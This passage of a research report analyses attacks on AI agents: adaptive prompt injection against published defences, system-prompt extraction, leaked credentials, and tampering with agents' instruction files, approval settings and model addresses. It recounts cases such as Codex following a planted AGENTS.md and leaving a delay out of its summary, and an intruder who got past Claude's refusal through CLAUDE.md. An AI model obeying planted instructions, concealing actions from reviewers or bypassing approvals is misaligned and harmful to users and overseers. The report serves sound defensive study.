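Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5-nano completed 80 percent of user tasks without an attack and 90 percent under attack by AutoInject. They attribute the increase to rewarding the attacker when the user's task succeeds. But they count a task under attack as completed if the task and the attack both succeed in the same attempt at least once, so part of the increase may come from giving the agent more chances.

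### Published defences and human attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed sets of old attacks or general-purpose methods that weren't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose and adjusted an attack for each defence, ran it with plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

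On AgentDojo, an adaptive attack defeated two defences that rely on prompt wording, one that marks the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent.

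Separate filters that scan for injections did little better. Three of the four the team tested let through more than 90 percent of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. The attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see.

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Using knowledge of this design raised the attack's success rate from 76 percent to 95 percent.

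These results on agents came from a search in which a language model proposed variations on the best attempts so far. The model's weights never changed, so it was not a trained attacker. Nasr and colleagues did train an attacker with reinforcement learning, but they used it on tasks without tools, where it succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time against three defences. Their study is strong evidence that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but much weaker evidence that the attacker has to be trained.

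AutoInject did far worse than Nasr and colleagues' search against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, succeeding in 7 of 32 cases (22 percent). Chen and colleagues had chosen the hardest tasks, and their attacker was much smaller. By their account, the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 800 attempts and could read everything the target wrote. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the search with their own small model, 260 attempts and no access to the target's text, its success rate on GPT-5-nano's banking tasks was 13.9 percent, compared with 36.6 percent for AutoInject. This favours training when attackers have equal resources, but real attackers can choose a better model.

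Nasr and colleagues also provide the best comparison with human attackers. In their online competition, more than 500 participants found successful attacks in every scenario despite limited information about the target. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases and the participants in 100 percent. The participants' figure counts a scenario as broken if any of them broke it, so it measures the group's ability rather than a typical participant's. For an agent that is open to the public, the group may be the more realistic opponent.

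### Evidence against strong claims

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested their own defence with an attacker modelled on AutoInject. The defence trains a model to have the same internal state just before it answers, whether or not the text contains an injection. They report "some difficulty reproducing these exact results" with the meaningless-looking endings that Chen and colleagues published as examples. Ordinary sentences written by hand succeeded 82 to 88 percent of the time on the same targets.

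Shah and colleagues attacked small open models that had no tools, and counted an attack as a success if the reply began with a particular word, so their result is not a failed replication of AutoInject on AgentDojo. They then gave their attacker hand-written examples in plain language and trained it. With eight attempts per case, it succeeded against undefended models almost every time. Their experience casts doubt on how well the strange endings work elsewhere, and shows that a person's examples can be a better starting point than a machine's. Chen and colleagues themselves suspect that their attacker took its most frequent ending from examples in its instructions rather than discovering it.

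With Shah and colleagues' defence in place, the trained attacker still succeeded in 37 percent of cases against one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B. A simpler defence, which trains the model to give the same answers with and without an injection, had done better against fixed attacks on that model but let through 57 percent of the trained attacker's attempts. Ranking defences by their results against fixed attacks can therefore put them in the wrong order.

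*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested a random-search version of AutoInject on a newer agent, GPT-5.4 operating a web browser. All 50 attempts failed, five on each of ten test cases. The test had a budget of 25 dollars and did not train an attacker model. Even if the attempts were independent, 50 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. The paper does not present the result as a limit on what the full method could achieve, but it does suggest that a cheap, brief version of the attack won't reliably work against a good browser agent.

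*Heads of Security* proposes a defence built into the model and reports that RL-Hammer had little success against it. During training, the attacker succeeded 3.2 percent of the time against GPT-OSS-20B with the defence and 98.4 percent of the time against an easier second target. The defence may be strong, or training may have concentrated on the easier target. Yin and colleagues suspect that training on two such different targets weakens RL-Hammer in general. An outside team would have to attack the defence before anyone relied on the 3.2 percent figure, because its inventors ran this attack themselves and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had first reported similar figures. Rates that developers publish for their own models need the same outside testing.

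### Transfer between models

Attackers who can't practise on the target have to practise on a substitute, but strings of odd tokens optimised for one model rarely work on another developer's. When Hofer and colleagues tried strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B on larger Qwen models, 22 to 36 percent of attempts succeeded. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was below 2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7 percent for strings meant to work across tasks.

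Results for trained attackers are less consistent. Chen and colleagues prepared AutoInject's endings on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models. When the attacker had the same goal in all 16 banking tasks, the endings succeeded 45 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test with eight cases from all four workplaces, they succeeded 56 percent of the time against Gemini. Eight cases are too few to explain the difference, and because the two Gemini results are so far apart, neither is a good guide to how the endings would do on other tasks.

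How well an attack works also depends on the kind of task the agent is doing. The general-purpose messages that GPT-5 developed on the office, banking and Slack tasks never worked against another copy of GPT-5 on the travel tasks. RL-Hammer, trained on banking tasks, succeeded against GPT-5-nano in two of the eight mixed cases, both involving banking.

The ideas behind attacks seem to transfer better than their exact text, as they did with KataGo. Hofer and colleagues found that messages claiming special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first try but mostly failed against GPT-5. Making the attacker's request look like part of the user's own task did work on GPT-5. Nasr and colleagues found that the same approach defeated one of the wording-based defences. A person who reads a few successful attacks could apply the idea behind them to an agent on which none of those attacks would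 work as written.

### Simulated tasks and live products

All these rates come from simulations or test prompts. OpenAI has used a trained attacker on a real product, its browser agent, but its staged example doesn't include a success rate. Several features of the benchmarks make attacks easier than they would be in a company.

Real attackers often can't see whether an attack worked. AutoInject receives feedback after every attempt on whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, and usually on whether it also completed the user's task. The fraudulent supplier would notice a payment, but couldn't tell if the invoice agent had prepared one and a clerk had rejected it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest preparing attacks offline, which again raises the problem of whether the attacks transfer to the real agent.

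AgentDojo also requires the agent to act immediately. When Chen and colleagues tried Claude Haiku 4.5, it kept asking for clarification before acting, and the benchmark could not handle the questions. In a real deployment, asking could stop an attack if the user reads the question carefully. The benchmark also has no clerk to approve payments, and it doesn't limit the length or format of the planted text, although the *AgentDojo* paper suggests adding such limits to make the attackers more realistic. An invoice system that accepts only a supplier number, a date and an amount would leave almost no room for the messages these attackers write.

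## What does an attacker gain by reading an agent's configuration?

An attacker who reads an agent's configuration learns what the agent can do and which checks an attack must get past, and sometimes finds working passwords. The attacker can also build a copy of the agent and practise on it without the owner noticing. Few experiments measure how much this knowledge raises an attack's success rate, and those that do mostly test minor details such as the user's name. Leaked credentials have a clearer value, because the attacker can use them to open a mailbox or a bank account without deceiving the agent.

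### What the configuration gives away

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques has an entry on collecting agents' configuration files from public sources. The entry lists system prompts, tool configuration, the files that control how an agent runs, and "skills and workflows", which often combine instructions with scripts for a particular job. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* covers searching a victim's own systems for similar information.

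Three narrower entries explain why an attacker would want it. According to MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, a tool list shows which actions the agent can take and how data could leave, for example by email. MITRE's *Embedded Knowledge* deals with the data an agent can reach, which helps an attacker pick out valuable targets. MITRE's *Activation Triggers* deals with the events that start an agent, such as an incoming message, since an outsider may be able to cause them. For the invoice agent, a leak could give a fraudster the following:

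| What leaks | What the fraudster learns | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent pays only against a matching order | The forged invoice must cite a real order |
| Tool definitions | The agent can read mail and prepare payments | The fraudster picks a goal the agent can carry out |
| Triggers | Any email with an invoice attached starts the agent | The fraudster can start it from outside |
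| Data sources | The agent can search the order database | The database may be worth stealing too |
| Approval settings | A clerk sees only payments above $5,000 | The fraudster asks for less |
| Credentials | The login for the finance mailbox | The fraudster reads the mail directly |

The approval limit is useful even to someone without an attacker model. A fraudster who doesn't know the limit might ask for $8,000, and the clerk would reject the payment. Knowing the limit lets the fraudster stay under it by asking for $4,900, even though the software enforces it correctly either way.

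### Files, dashboards and the agent's own answers

Some configuration is visible because nobody secured it. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes thousands of control panels for the personal-agent software OpenClaw and Moltbot that anyone on the internet could reach and take over. It also describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own servers, that left roughly 300,000 servers leaking prompts, keys and other settings. Check Point sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but exposed servers are a long-standing problem.

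An attacker can also ask the agent for its system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2 percent of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions) would reveal theirs. Prompts are probably harder to get from business agents. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) tested an existing extraction method and found that it did worse on longer, more structured prompts, and worse still when software removed everything but the final answer from the output. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) also found short prompts easier to extract, and found that telling the model not to disclose its prompt helps. The fraudulent supplier may not get any reply, because the invoice agent may never write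 back to suppliers.

Researchers have also trained attacker models to extract system prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) lists LeakAgent and PLeak. LeakAgent is trained with reinforcement learning to extract private information, including system prompts. PLeak prepares its questions on surrogate models.

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied six popular coding agents and easily outperformed PLeak with a simpler idea. A model that refuses to print its instructions in a chat may still copy them into a tool call, where it is only filling in required fields, so the researchers connected their own tool and read what the agents sent to it. On simulated versions of the six agents, the recovered prompts scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for similarity of meaning to the reference prompts, where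 1 is a perfect match. The older methods stayed below 0.70, and PLeak, which used questions prepared on a much older model, stayed below 0.25. The recovered wording was less exact, with an edit distance between 0.38 and 0.65, where 0 means identical text. The reference prompts came from a public collection of leaks, so only the vendors can check their accuracy.

Xie and colleagues did this on their own machines. A vendor ships the same prompt to every customer, so a prompt extracted from one copy is also the prompt in the victim's copy. A fraudster can't buy a copy of the company's own instructions to its invoice agent, but if the company had bought the whole agent from a vendor, the fraudster could become a customer and study it at leisure.

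An attacker can sometimes get an agent's prompt without questioning the agent. *Just Ask* (2026) compared a prompt that its system had extracted by questioning a coding agent with one that others had recovered by taking apart the agent's published software package, which put the prompt on the disk of anyone who installed it. The wording differed, but both versions contained the same operating rules.

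### Credentials in published packages

The best count of leaked agent settings covers one file, the local settings file that Claude Code keeps inside a project folder. Claude Code asks its user before running a command that it doesn't yet have permission to run. If the user chooses "allow always", it saves the exact command in that file, including any password or access token typed into it. Developers who publish their project on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, may upload the file too, because npm doesn't leave it out by default.

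Check Point Research reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 published packages contained the file, and that about one in 13 of those files held live credentials. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, which describes the scan, reports that the credentials were in 33 files across 30 packages. They included npm publishing tokens, GitHub and Hugging Face tokens, and npm usernames and passwords in plain text. Some of the credentials may not have been live, since they also included test logins for developers' local accounts and Lakera doesn't report trying any of them.

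Thirty packages are fewer than one in 1,500 of those scanned. That rate is a poor measure of how often Claude Code users make this mistake, because many of the other packages must come from developers who don't use Claude Code. The scan also looked for only one file from one agent in one registry, so it would have missed leaks anywhere else. Each leak can do a lot of harm, because a thief with an npm publishing token can release an altered version of the package. npm keeps published versions permanently, so withdrawing the package doesn't help and the developer has to replace the credential.

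The other 395 files also leaked information, since each one lists commands that the agent will run without asking. An attacker who wants to get a harmful action past the developer could start from that list.

Check Point describes a campaign called Bissa Scanner that took logins for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI providers from more than 30,000 exposed configuration files. These logins mostly let criminals use or resell someone else's AI account, and wouldn't necessarily give access to a company's agent. The invoice agent's bank login, by contrast, would be worth more than control of the agent.

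### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker who reads the configuration but gets no credentials mainly gains grey-box access instead of black-box access. The fraudster can build a copy of the agent by giving a model the leaked prompt and tool list, connect it to a fake mailbox and payment queue, and see how it handles a forged invoice. The copy is a surrogate, like the imitation malware detectors that MalGAN trained, but the fraudster assembles it from known parts instead of inferring it from thousands of the target's answers.

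An attacker can also see much more of what the copy does than of what the real agent does. *VeriGrey* (2026), a method for testing agents, uses the sequence of tools an agent calls to guide its search for injections that work. A fraudster watching the real invoice agent sees only whether a payment is made, but on the copy can see that the agent looked up the order, found a mismatch and stopped.

Mistakes on the copy alert nobody at the company. Suppose a forged invoice works with probability p, each failure has a probability q of alerting someone, and the fraudster keeps trying until one or the other happens. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before anyone notices is

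p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 2 percent and q = 5 percent, the chance is about 29 percent. If rehearsal produces an invoice that works 40 percent of the time, the chance rises to 93 percent. Even if the copy is poor, and the invoice that did well on it works on the real agent only 10 percent of the time, the chance is 69 percent.

Researchers train attacks on a stand-in agent when the target gives no feedback. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies an attacker who can send a personal agent only one email and wants to plant a false memory that takes effect in a later session. The attacker would never find out whether the email worked, so the researchers trained an attacker model on a "shadow agent" with the same general design. They scored each email from 0 to 1 by how the shadow agent behaved while handling it, so that partial progress counted too.

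An attacker can sometimes build a good copy of an agent without a leaked configuration. The attacker in *SEAL* (2026) knows which tool server the victim uses but nothing about the victim's model or requests, and prepares the attack on invented tasks with a different model. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) assumes an attacker with even less access, who can't see the victim's tool library or query the victim and makes up substitutes for everything. Both attackers can already rehearse their attacks without a leak, though a leak would improve the rehearsal.

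The leaked files also don't contain the model's weights. If the company rents a commercial model and the files identify it, the fraudster can rent the same one. The company won't see the rehearsals, but the model's provider could notice them and cut them off. With an open-weight model, no provider is watching and the fraudster can make unlimited attempts. If the fraudster guesses the wrong model, much of the work may be wasted, since the token strings that Hofer and colleagues prepared on a small open model almost never worked on GPT-5. The model's name may therefore be more useful to an attacker than the prompt's wording, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

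### How much is the knowledge worth?

*AgentDojo* tests this in a small experiment that varies what the attacker knows. Its standard attack message addresses the model and the user by name. The table gives the share of the 629 test cases in which the target, GPT-4o, carried out the attacker's goal.

| How the message referred to the model and the user | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither named | 45.8% |
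| User named correctly | 46.1% |
| Model named correctly | 44.8% |
| Both named correctly | 47.7% |
| User named wrongly | 23.2% |
| Model named wrongly | 23.7% |

Knowing both names raised the attacker's success rate by 1.9 percentage points, or 12 more cases out of 629. That could be chance, since each rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. A wrong guess lowered the rate by more than 22 points, but an attacker who is unsure can avoid this by leaving names out. On these figures, using the user's name helps on average only if the attacker is about 99 percent sure of it.

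A wrong guess may not always reduce an attack's success by much. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) made a similar comparison with attacks that steal personal data. Correct names raised the success rate by 4.1 percent, and wrong ones lowered it only slightly.

Hofer and colleagues varied whether the attacker knew the user's exact task and the data in the agent's environment. With GPT-5 as the attacker model, messages tailored to a known task and messages meant for any task both succeeded in about 45 percent of attempts on Qwen3-4B. With the weaker GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the tailored messages succeeded in 36.6 percent of attempts, more than three times as often as the general ones. Such knowledge may therefore compensate for a weaker attacker model, and matter less as attacker models improve. The comparison isn't clean, though, because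 each tailored message had to work on only one task, which is easier.

Knowing an agent's defence seems to help an attacker more than knowing its tool names. Knowledge of the MELON defence raised Nasr and colleagues' success rate against it by 19 percentage points. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know only the tool names and the agent's general behaviour from those who also know its defence, and argues that only tests with attackers who know the defence can support a claim of robustness.

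Xie and colleagues come closest to showing how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. They used the prompts they had extracted to tailor an injection to each of the six coding agents, and got all six to run commands they chose. They mainly compared their attacks with older ones, so the results don't isolate how much the leaked prompts helped. Their description suggests the prompts helped modestly. All six attacks used one template, which they tailored by inserting the right tool name, matching the format of the agent's prompt and avoiding phrases that made that particular agent refuse.

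This evidence is thin, because none of these experiments compares an attacker who has the system prompt and tool list with one who doesn't. Hofer and colleagues assume every attacker has both. The benchmarks also can't measure the fraudster's most obvious gain, which is knowing what approval limit to stay under, because AgentDojo has no such limit.

### Should a system prompt be a secret?

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises companies in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. In its view, if a leak lets an attacker exceed a spending limit, the fault lies with whoever left the limit to the model instead of enforcing it in software, and a password exposed by a leak should never have been in the prompt. OWASP adds that attackers can work out most of a prompt's rules anyway by using the system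 and watching how it responds.

Others treat the prompt as an asset to guard. *Module 7*, training material from the security vendor F5, compares a leaked prompt to leaked source code, and researchers continue to publish ways of detecting extraction attempts. The comparison is a good one, but it supports both sides. Plenty of secure software has public source code, but many companies keep theirs private, partly because publishing it would make flaws easier for attackers to find.

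OWASP is right that a company shouldn't rely on its prompt staying secret. The extraction results make that assumption unwise for any agent and hopeless for one sold to the public. But OWASP goes too far in attributing all of the real risk to the underlying weaknesses. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt reveals a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. Moving that limit into software stops anyone from exceeding it, but an attacker who has read it still knows how much to ask for. Knowing the invoice agent's approval limit would help an attacker in the same way, and most finance departments wouldn't tell their suppliers what it was.

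A fraudster could find the limit without a leak. If invoices that went to the clerk were paid more slowly, the fraudster could use seven invoices of well-chosen sizes to locate a limit anywhere between zero and $10,000 to within $100. But those invoices would be in the company's records, and someone might question any of them, whereas the company would see no sign that the fraudster had read the limit in a leaked file.

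## What does an attacker gain by changing an agent's configuration?

An attacker who can change an agent's configuration can give it standing instructions, switch off its approval prompts or replace its model with a server that the attacker runs. The change lasts until someone notices it, and the attacker doesn't need a trained model to make it. The advantage over a crafted input is greatest for settings, because software enforces them, and smaller for instruction files, because the model may refuse to follow them. Websites, strangers' code projects and the agents themselves can sometimes write these files, so some vendors' claim that anyone who can write them has already broken in is true only in some cases.

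### Why write access can beat a clever input

According to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, a changed configuration lasts longer than any single agent, affects every agent that shares it, and can disable the settings that make an agent wait for human approval. MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* reproduces the ATLAS entry. An attacker also benefits because the agent trusts the altered files and because editing them requires no trained model.

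Text hidden in an invoice works only if the model follows it instead of the company's rules. The model treats a line in the bookkeeping rules file as one of those rules. If the line gives a new bank account for a supplier, it doesn't conflict with the agent's other instructions, so the agent uses the new account. The model may still refuse a rule that looks suspicious, so changing an instruction file improves the attacker's odds but doesn't guarantee success. The effect of changing an approval limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

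A forged invoice usually affects only the session in which the agent reads it, while a changed configuration file affects every session until someone restores it. Suppose the agent handles 40 invoices a day and a planted rule goes unnoticed for five days. If the agent follows the rule for only 5 percent of those 200 invoices, it misdirects ten payments on average. A single forged invoice that works 40 percent of the time misdirects an average of 0.4 payments. The actual number of payments misdirected by the rule could be far from ten, because a model that ignores the rule once may ignore it every time. Unpaid suppliers are likely to complain, so a rule that works often won't stay hidden for long.

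The contents of instruction files also persist within a session. Long-running agents summarise earlier conversation to save space, and the summary may omit text from a web page or email. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) says that the contents of AGENTS.md survive this process, and that reviewers rarely check these files as closely as other configuration.

If all the company's branches load the same rules file, one edit affects every branch's agent, whereas a fraudster using invoices would have to send one to each branch. Sharing the file also helps the company, because any branch may spot the change and one correction fixes all the agents.

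Approval settings show the difference between reading an agent's configuration and changing it. A fraudster who has read that the clerk sees only payments above $5,000 has to ask for no more than that to avoid review. One who can raise the limit to $500,000 can take far more in one payment, which no wording in an invoice could achieve. However, changing the agent's settings won't remove controls outside the configuration, such as a second signature that the bank requires.

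An attacker can change an approval limit by editing one number, whereas AutoInject needed up to 260 attempts on each test case. Planting instructions takes more care than editing a number because the model has to follow them. Still, the known cases of tampering, described below, relied on stolen access, software flaws or plausible wording, and there is no mention of a trained attacker model in any of the accounts.

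### The system prompt

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could find the change because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company reversed it once they pointed it out.

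A second change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, had wider effects. Someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person responsible, but promised extra checks on employees, public copies of its prompts and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

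Both changes took effect across Grok's conversations without anyone having to deceive the model. They are weaker evidence about agents that handle money, since Grok was answering questions and the damage came from what it wrote. The public account comes almost entirely from xAI, which had reason to blame a single person. Both changes were also easy to notice because they concerned famous people and a heated political topic, while a line that redirected one supplier's payments would not attract such attention.

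Harmful instructions needn't look harmful either. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that in July 2025, an update to xAI's code accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, during which Grok published posts that its developers later called "horrific behavior". According to xAI's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), the company had to run experiments on the prompt to find the cause, which it traced to three lines that asked Grok, roughly, to be blunt, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. A reviewer looking for malicious text could easily have approved all three.

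### Instruction files

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NVIDIA's security team wrote a software library that overwrote the project's AGENTS.md file if it detected that it was running inside Codex, and otherwise behaved normally. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting in a very small program.

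Codex followed the planted file instead. It added a five-minute delay to the program, left the delay out of its description of the work, and inserted a comment with a request for AI summarisers to omit it too. The summary for reviewers did not mention the delay, though a reviewer who read the code would have seen it. NVIDIA describes a single scenario and gives no success rate. Two of the remedies it recommends are its own tools.

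In a case from October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The customer's coding agent had read the file and tried to install a harmful package from npm, but Forever's software stopped it. Nobody knew how the file had got there. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, a website can save a file to that folder without a click, and the warnings that operating systems show before running a downloaded program don't apply to plain text.

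Forever's researchers then tried the file on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex ran the program in more than 90 percent of attempts, whatever task the user had given it. The file was long and read like dull engineering guidance, which mattered because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there.

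Against Claude Code, the researchers had to write a different file, which asked the agent to save a small settings change. The change sent the agent's requests to the researchers' server, which the file presented as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code saved the change about 50 percent of the time. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the two files asked for different things, but the researchers did find Claude Code much harder to fool.

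In Forever's tests, Codex nearly always decided to run the attacker's command, which suggests that the model's own judgement provides little protection. *The Miasma Worm Targets Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) called Codex's defence against planted AGENTS.md files strong because the file can't run a command by itself. The model has to decide to run it, and the user may then have to approve it. User approval doesn't help when Codex runs unattended, and Backslash, another security vendor, points out that Codex has a mode for such work in which it follows AGENTS.md without asking about individual commands.

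The number of people the Downloads attack could reach is less certain. Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder at least occasionally, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* counts more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Forever sells agent monitoring, so its customers probably use agents more than most people do. Clubic also notes that the news site Bleeping Computer tested the download step with a harmless file and found that it worked. That step is the only part of the attack that anyone outside Forever is known to have confirmed.

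### Approval settings

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life, including email, calendar and programs. By default, OpenClaw asks the user before running dangerous commands. The user can also confine commands to a container, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer.

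In early 2026, a researcher at depthfirst, a company that sells code-scanning software, found a way around both protections, described in the company's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). The victim only had to visit a malicious web page. OpenClaw's control panel then sent the attacker a token, a key that gave access to the agent. The victim's browser relayed the attacker's commands to the agent, even if the agent accepted connections only from the computer it ran on.

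The stolen token let the attacker read the victim's messages and act through the agent. To run any program they liked, the attacker also had to use the token to change two settings. One change stopped the agent from asking for approval, and the other moved its commands out of the container. The token allowed both changes because OpenClaw managed these protections through the same interface that the token unlocked. The attack took milliseconds and did not involve persuading a language model.

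The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a clerk's login that gives access to both the payment queue and the page where the company sets the approval limit. Someone who stole the login could remove the limit before making a payment.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw before depthfirst published its account. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The rating reflects what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has done it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) does not mark the flaw as one that attackers are known to have used.

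### The model's address

An attacker who changes the model's address receives everything the scaffolding sends there, including the system prompt, the user's requests and the contents of any files the agent has read. The attacker's server can also write the replies, so it can send back a harmful tool call directly, without having to persuade the model to make one as an injection would.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that Claude Code read the address for its model requests from a settings file inside the project folder. Anyone who could commit changes to the project could edit the file, and everyone who downloaded the project received it. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a new folder, but it sent requests to that address before the user answered. Each request included the user's API key for Anthropic's service, so an attacker who changed the address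 to their own server could get the key as soon as the user opened the folder.

The key could expose colleagues' work too, because Anthropic's service lets a team share files in a workspace, and any key belonging to the workspace could reach them. Users couldn't download files that a colleague had uploaded, but the researchers used the key to ask Claude for an exact copy, which they could download because Claude had made it. They could also delete files or upload false ones.

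Anthropic fixed this flaw in December 2025, two months before Donenfeld and Vanunu published their account for Check Point, and had already fixed two related ones. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it contacts any server.

In Forever's test on Claude Code, the researchers redirected the agent, captured the user's login token and used it to take over the account without running any code on the victim's computer. The next time Claude Code started in the folder, their server could pose as the model and order commands to run without the sandbox that normally confines them. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code within the same session.

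A fraudster who changed the address would have only partial control of the invoice agent. The scaffolding would still limit which tools the false model could call, and the clerk would still see payments above $5,000. The fraudster would also have to change the approval limit to take a larger sum.

### Tools and memory

An attacker can alter an agent's tools without changing its instructions or model. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers changes to a tool's description, parameters, internal logic or output. Suppose a fraudster alters the invoice agent's order-lookup tool so that it always finds an order matching the fraudster's invoice. The agent then follows every rule and still prepares the payment. Training the model to resist injections wouldn't help, because the agent receives no instruction it should refuse.

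Attackers can also add their own tools. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that the Codex attack Forever reproduced added a tool server to the agent's computer-wide settings, so every later session loaded it in any folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu similarly found that a project in Claude Code could define a tool server and, in a second file, approve it on the user's behalf. The server's start-up command then ran before the user could read the warning about it. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025.

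Memory is the easiest part of an agent for an outsider to reach, because the agent writes to it during normal work. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* includes attacks in which someone asks a model to remember a false preference or instruction. *From Storage to Steering* showed that a short conversation can be enough to plant a false memory. Planted memories have a narrower reach than a shared rules file because they usually affect only the agents that use that memory. They also work only when the agent retrieves them and the model acts on them.

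In February 2026, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack that combined several of these steps. PromptRiskDB's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, which copies the ATLAS entry with its case studies, describes how a web page with hidden instructions led OpenClaw to run a script. The script added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the attacker needed a clever input only once, to get the first change made, and could then keep sending new orders.

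### Attacks in the wild and demonstrations

PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry rates configuration tampering as "demonstrated". MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines this as having worked in an exercise on a realistic system. The next level, "realized", requires a real incident. All three case studies in the copy are exercises, but several cases from 2026 seem to qualify as "realized".

The clearest example is the Miasma worm, a self-spreading program that steals credentials. On 5 June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's code repositories after the worm planted files in them. According to Vaughan's account, which draws on the security companies StepSecurity and SafeDep, these included settings files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI with hooks, which are commands that the software runs automatically at certain moments. The hooks launched the worm as soon as a developer opened the project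 in one of these agents. For Cursor, another coding agent, the worm used a rules file that the model had to follow. The worm then used the stolen credentials to write to the victims' own repositories and spread further. Four days later, its source code was published, with support for fifteen tools.

Using a detection service it sells, Google also found suspicious files in circulation. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a task file in a supposed coding challenge that downloaded and ran code when someone opened the project. Google linked the file to a hacking group it tracks, and the methods resembled those of campaigns often attributed to North Korea. Two other files were settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to little-known third-party servers. Their purpose is harder to determine because each included an API key for the service, so some users may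 have installed them deliberately to get cheaper access, unaware of what the operator could read.

An intruder can also reconfigure their own agent rather than a victim's. ETN, summarising a Check Point report, describes someone who did this while using Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first, so the intruder put instructions for penetration testing into CLAUDE.md, and every later session loaded them. The intruder typed 1,088 instructions over 34 sessions, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands. The case shows why an attacker would prefer one lasting change to arguing with a model in every session.

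| Case | What changed | Kind of evidence | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February and May 2025 | System prompt | Real changes, apparently by insiders | xAI was explaining its own failure |
| NVIDIA's Codex test | Instruction file | Demonstration | Recommends its own tools |
| Forever Security's find | Instruction file, then settings | Real file, blocked; success rates from the laboratory | Sells agent monitoring |
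| OpenClaw flaw | Approval and container settings | Demonstration | depthfirst sells code scanning |
| Claude Code flaws | Tool approval, model address | Demonstration | Check Point sells security products |
| HiddenLayer on OpenClaw | Future system prompts | Demonstration | Sells AI security |
| Miasma worm | Hooks and rules files | Real attack | Account draws on security vendors |
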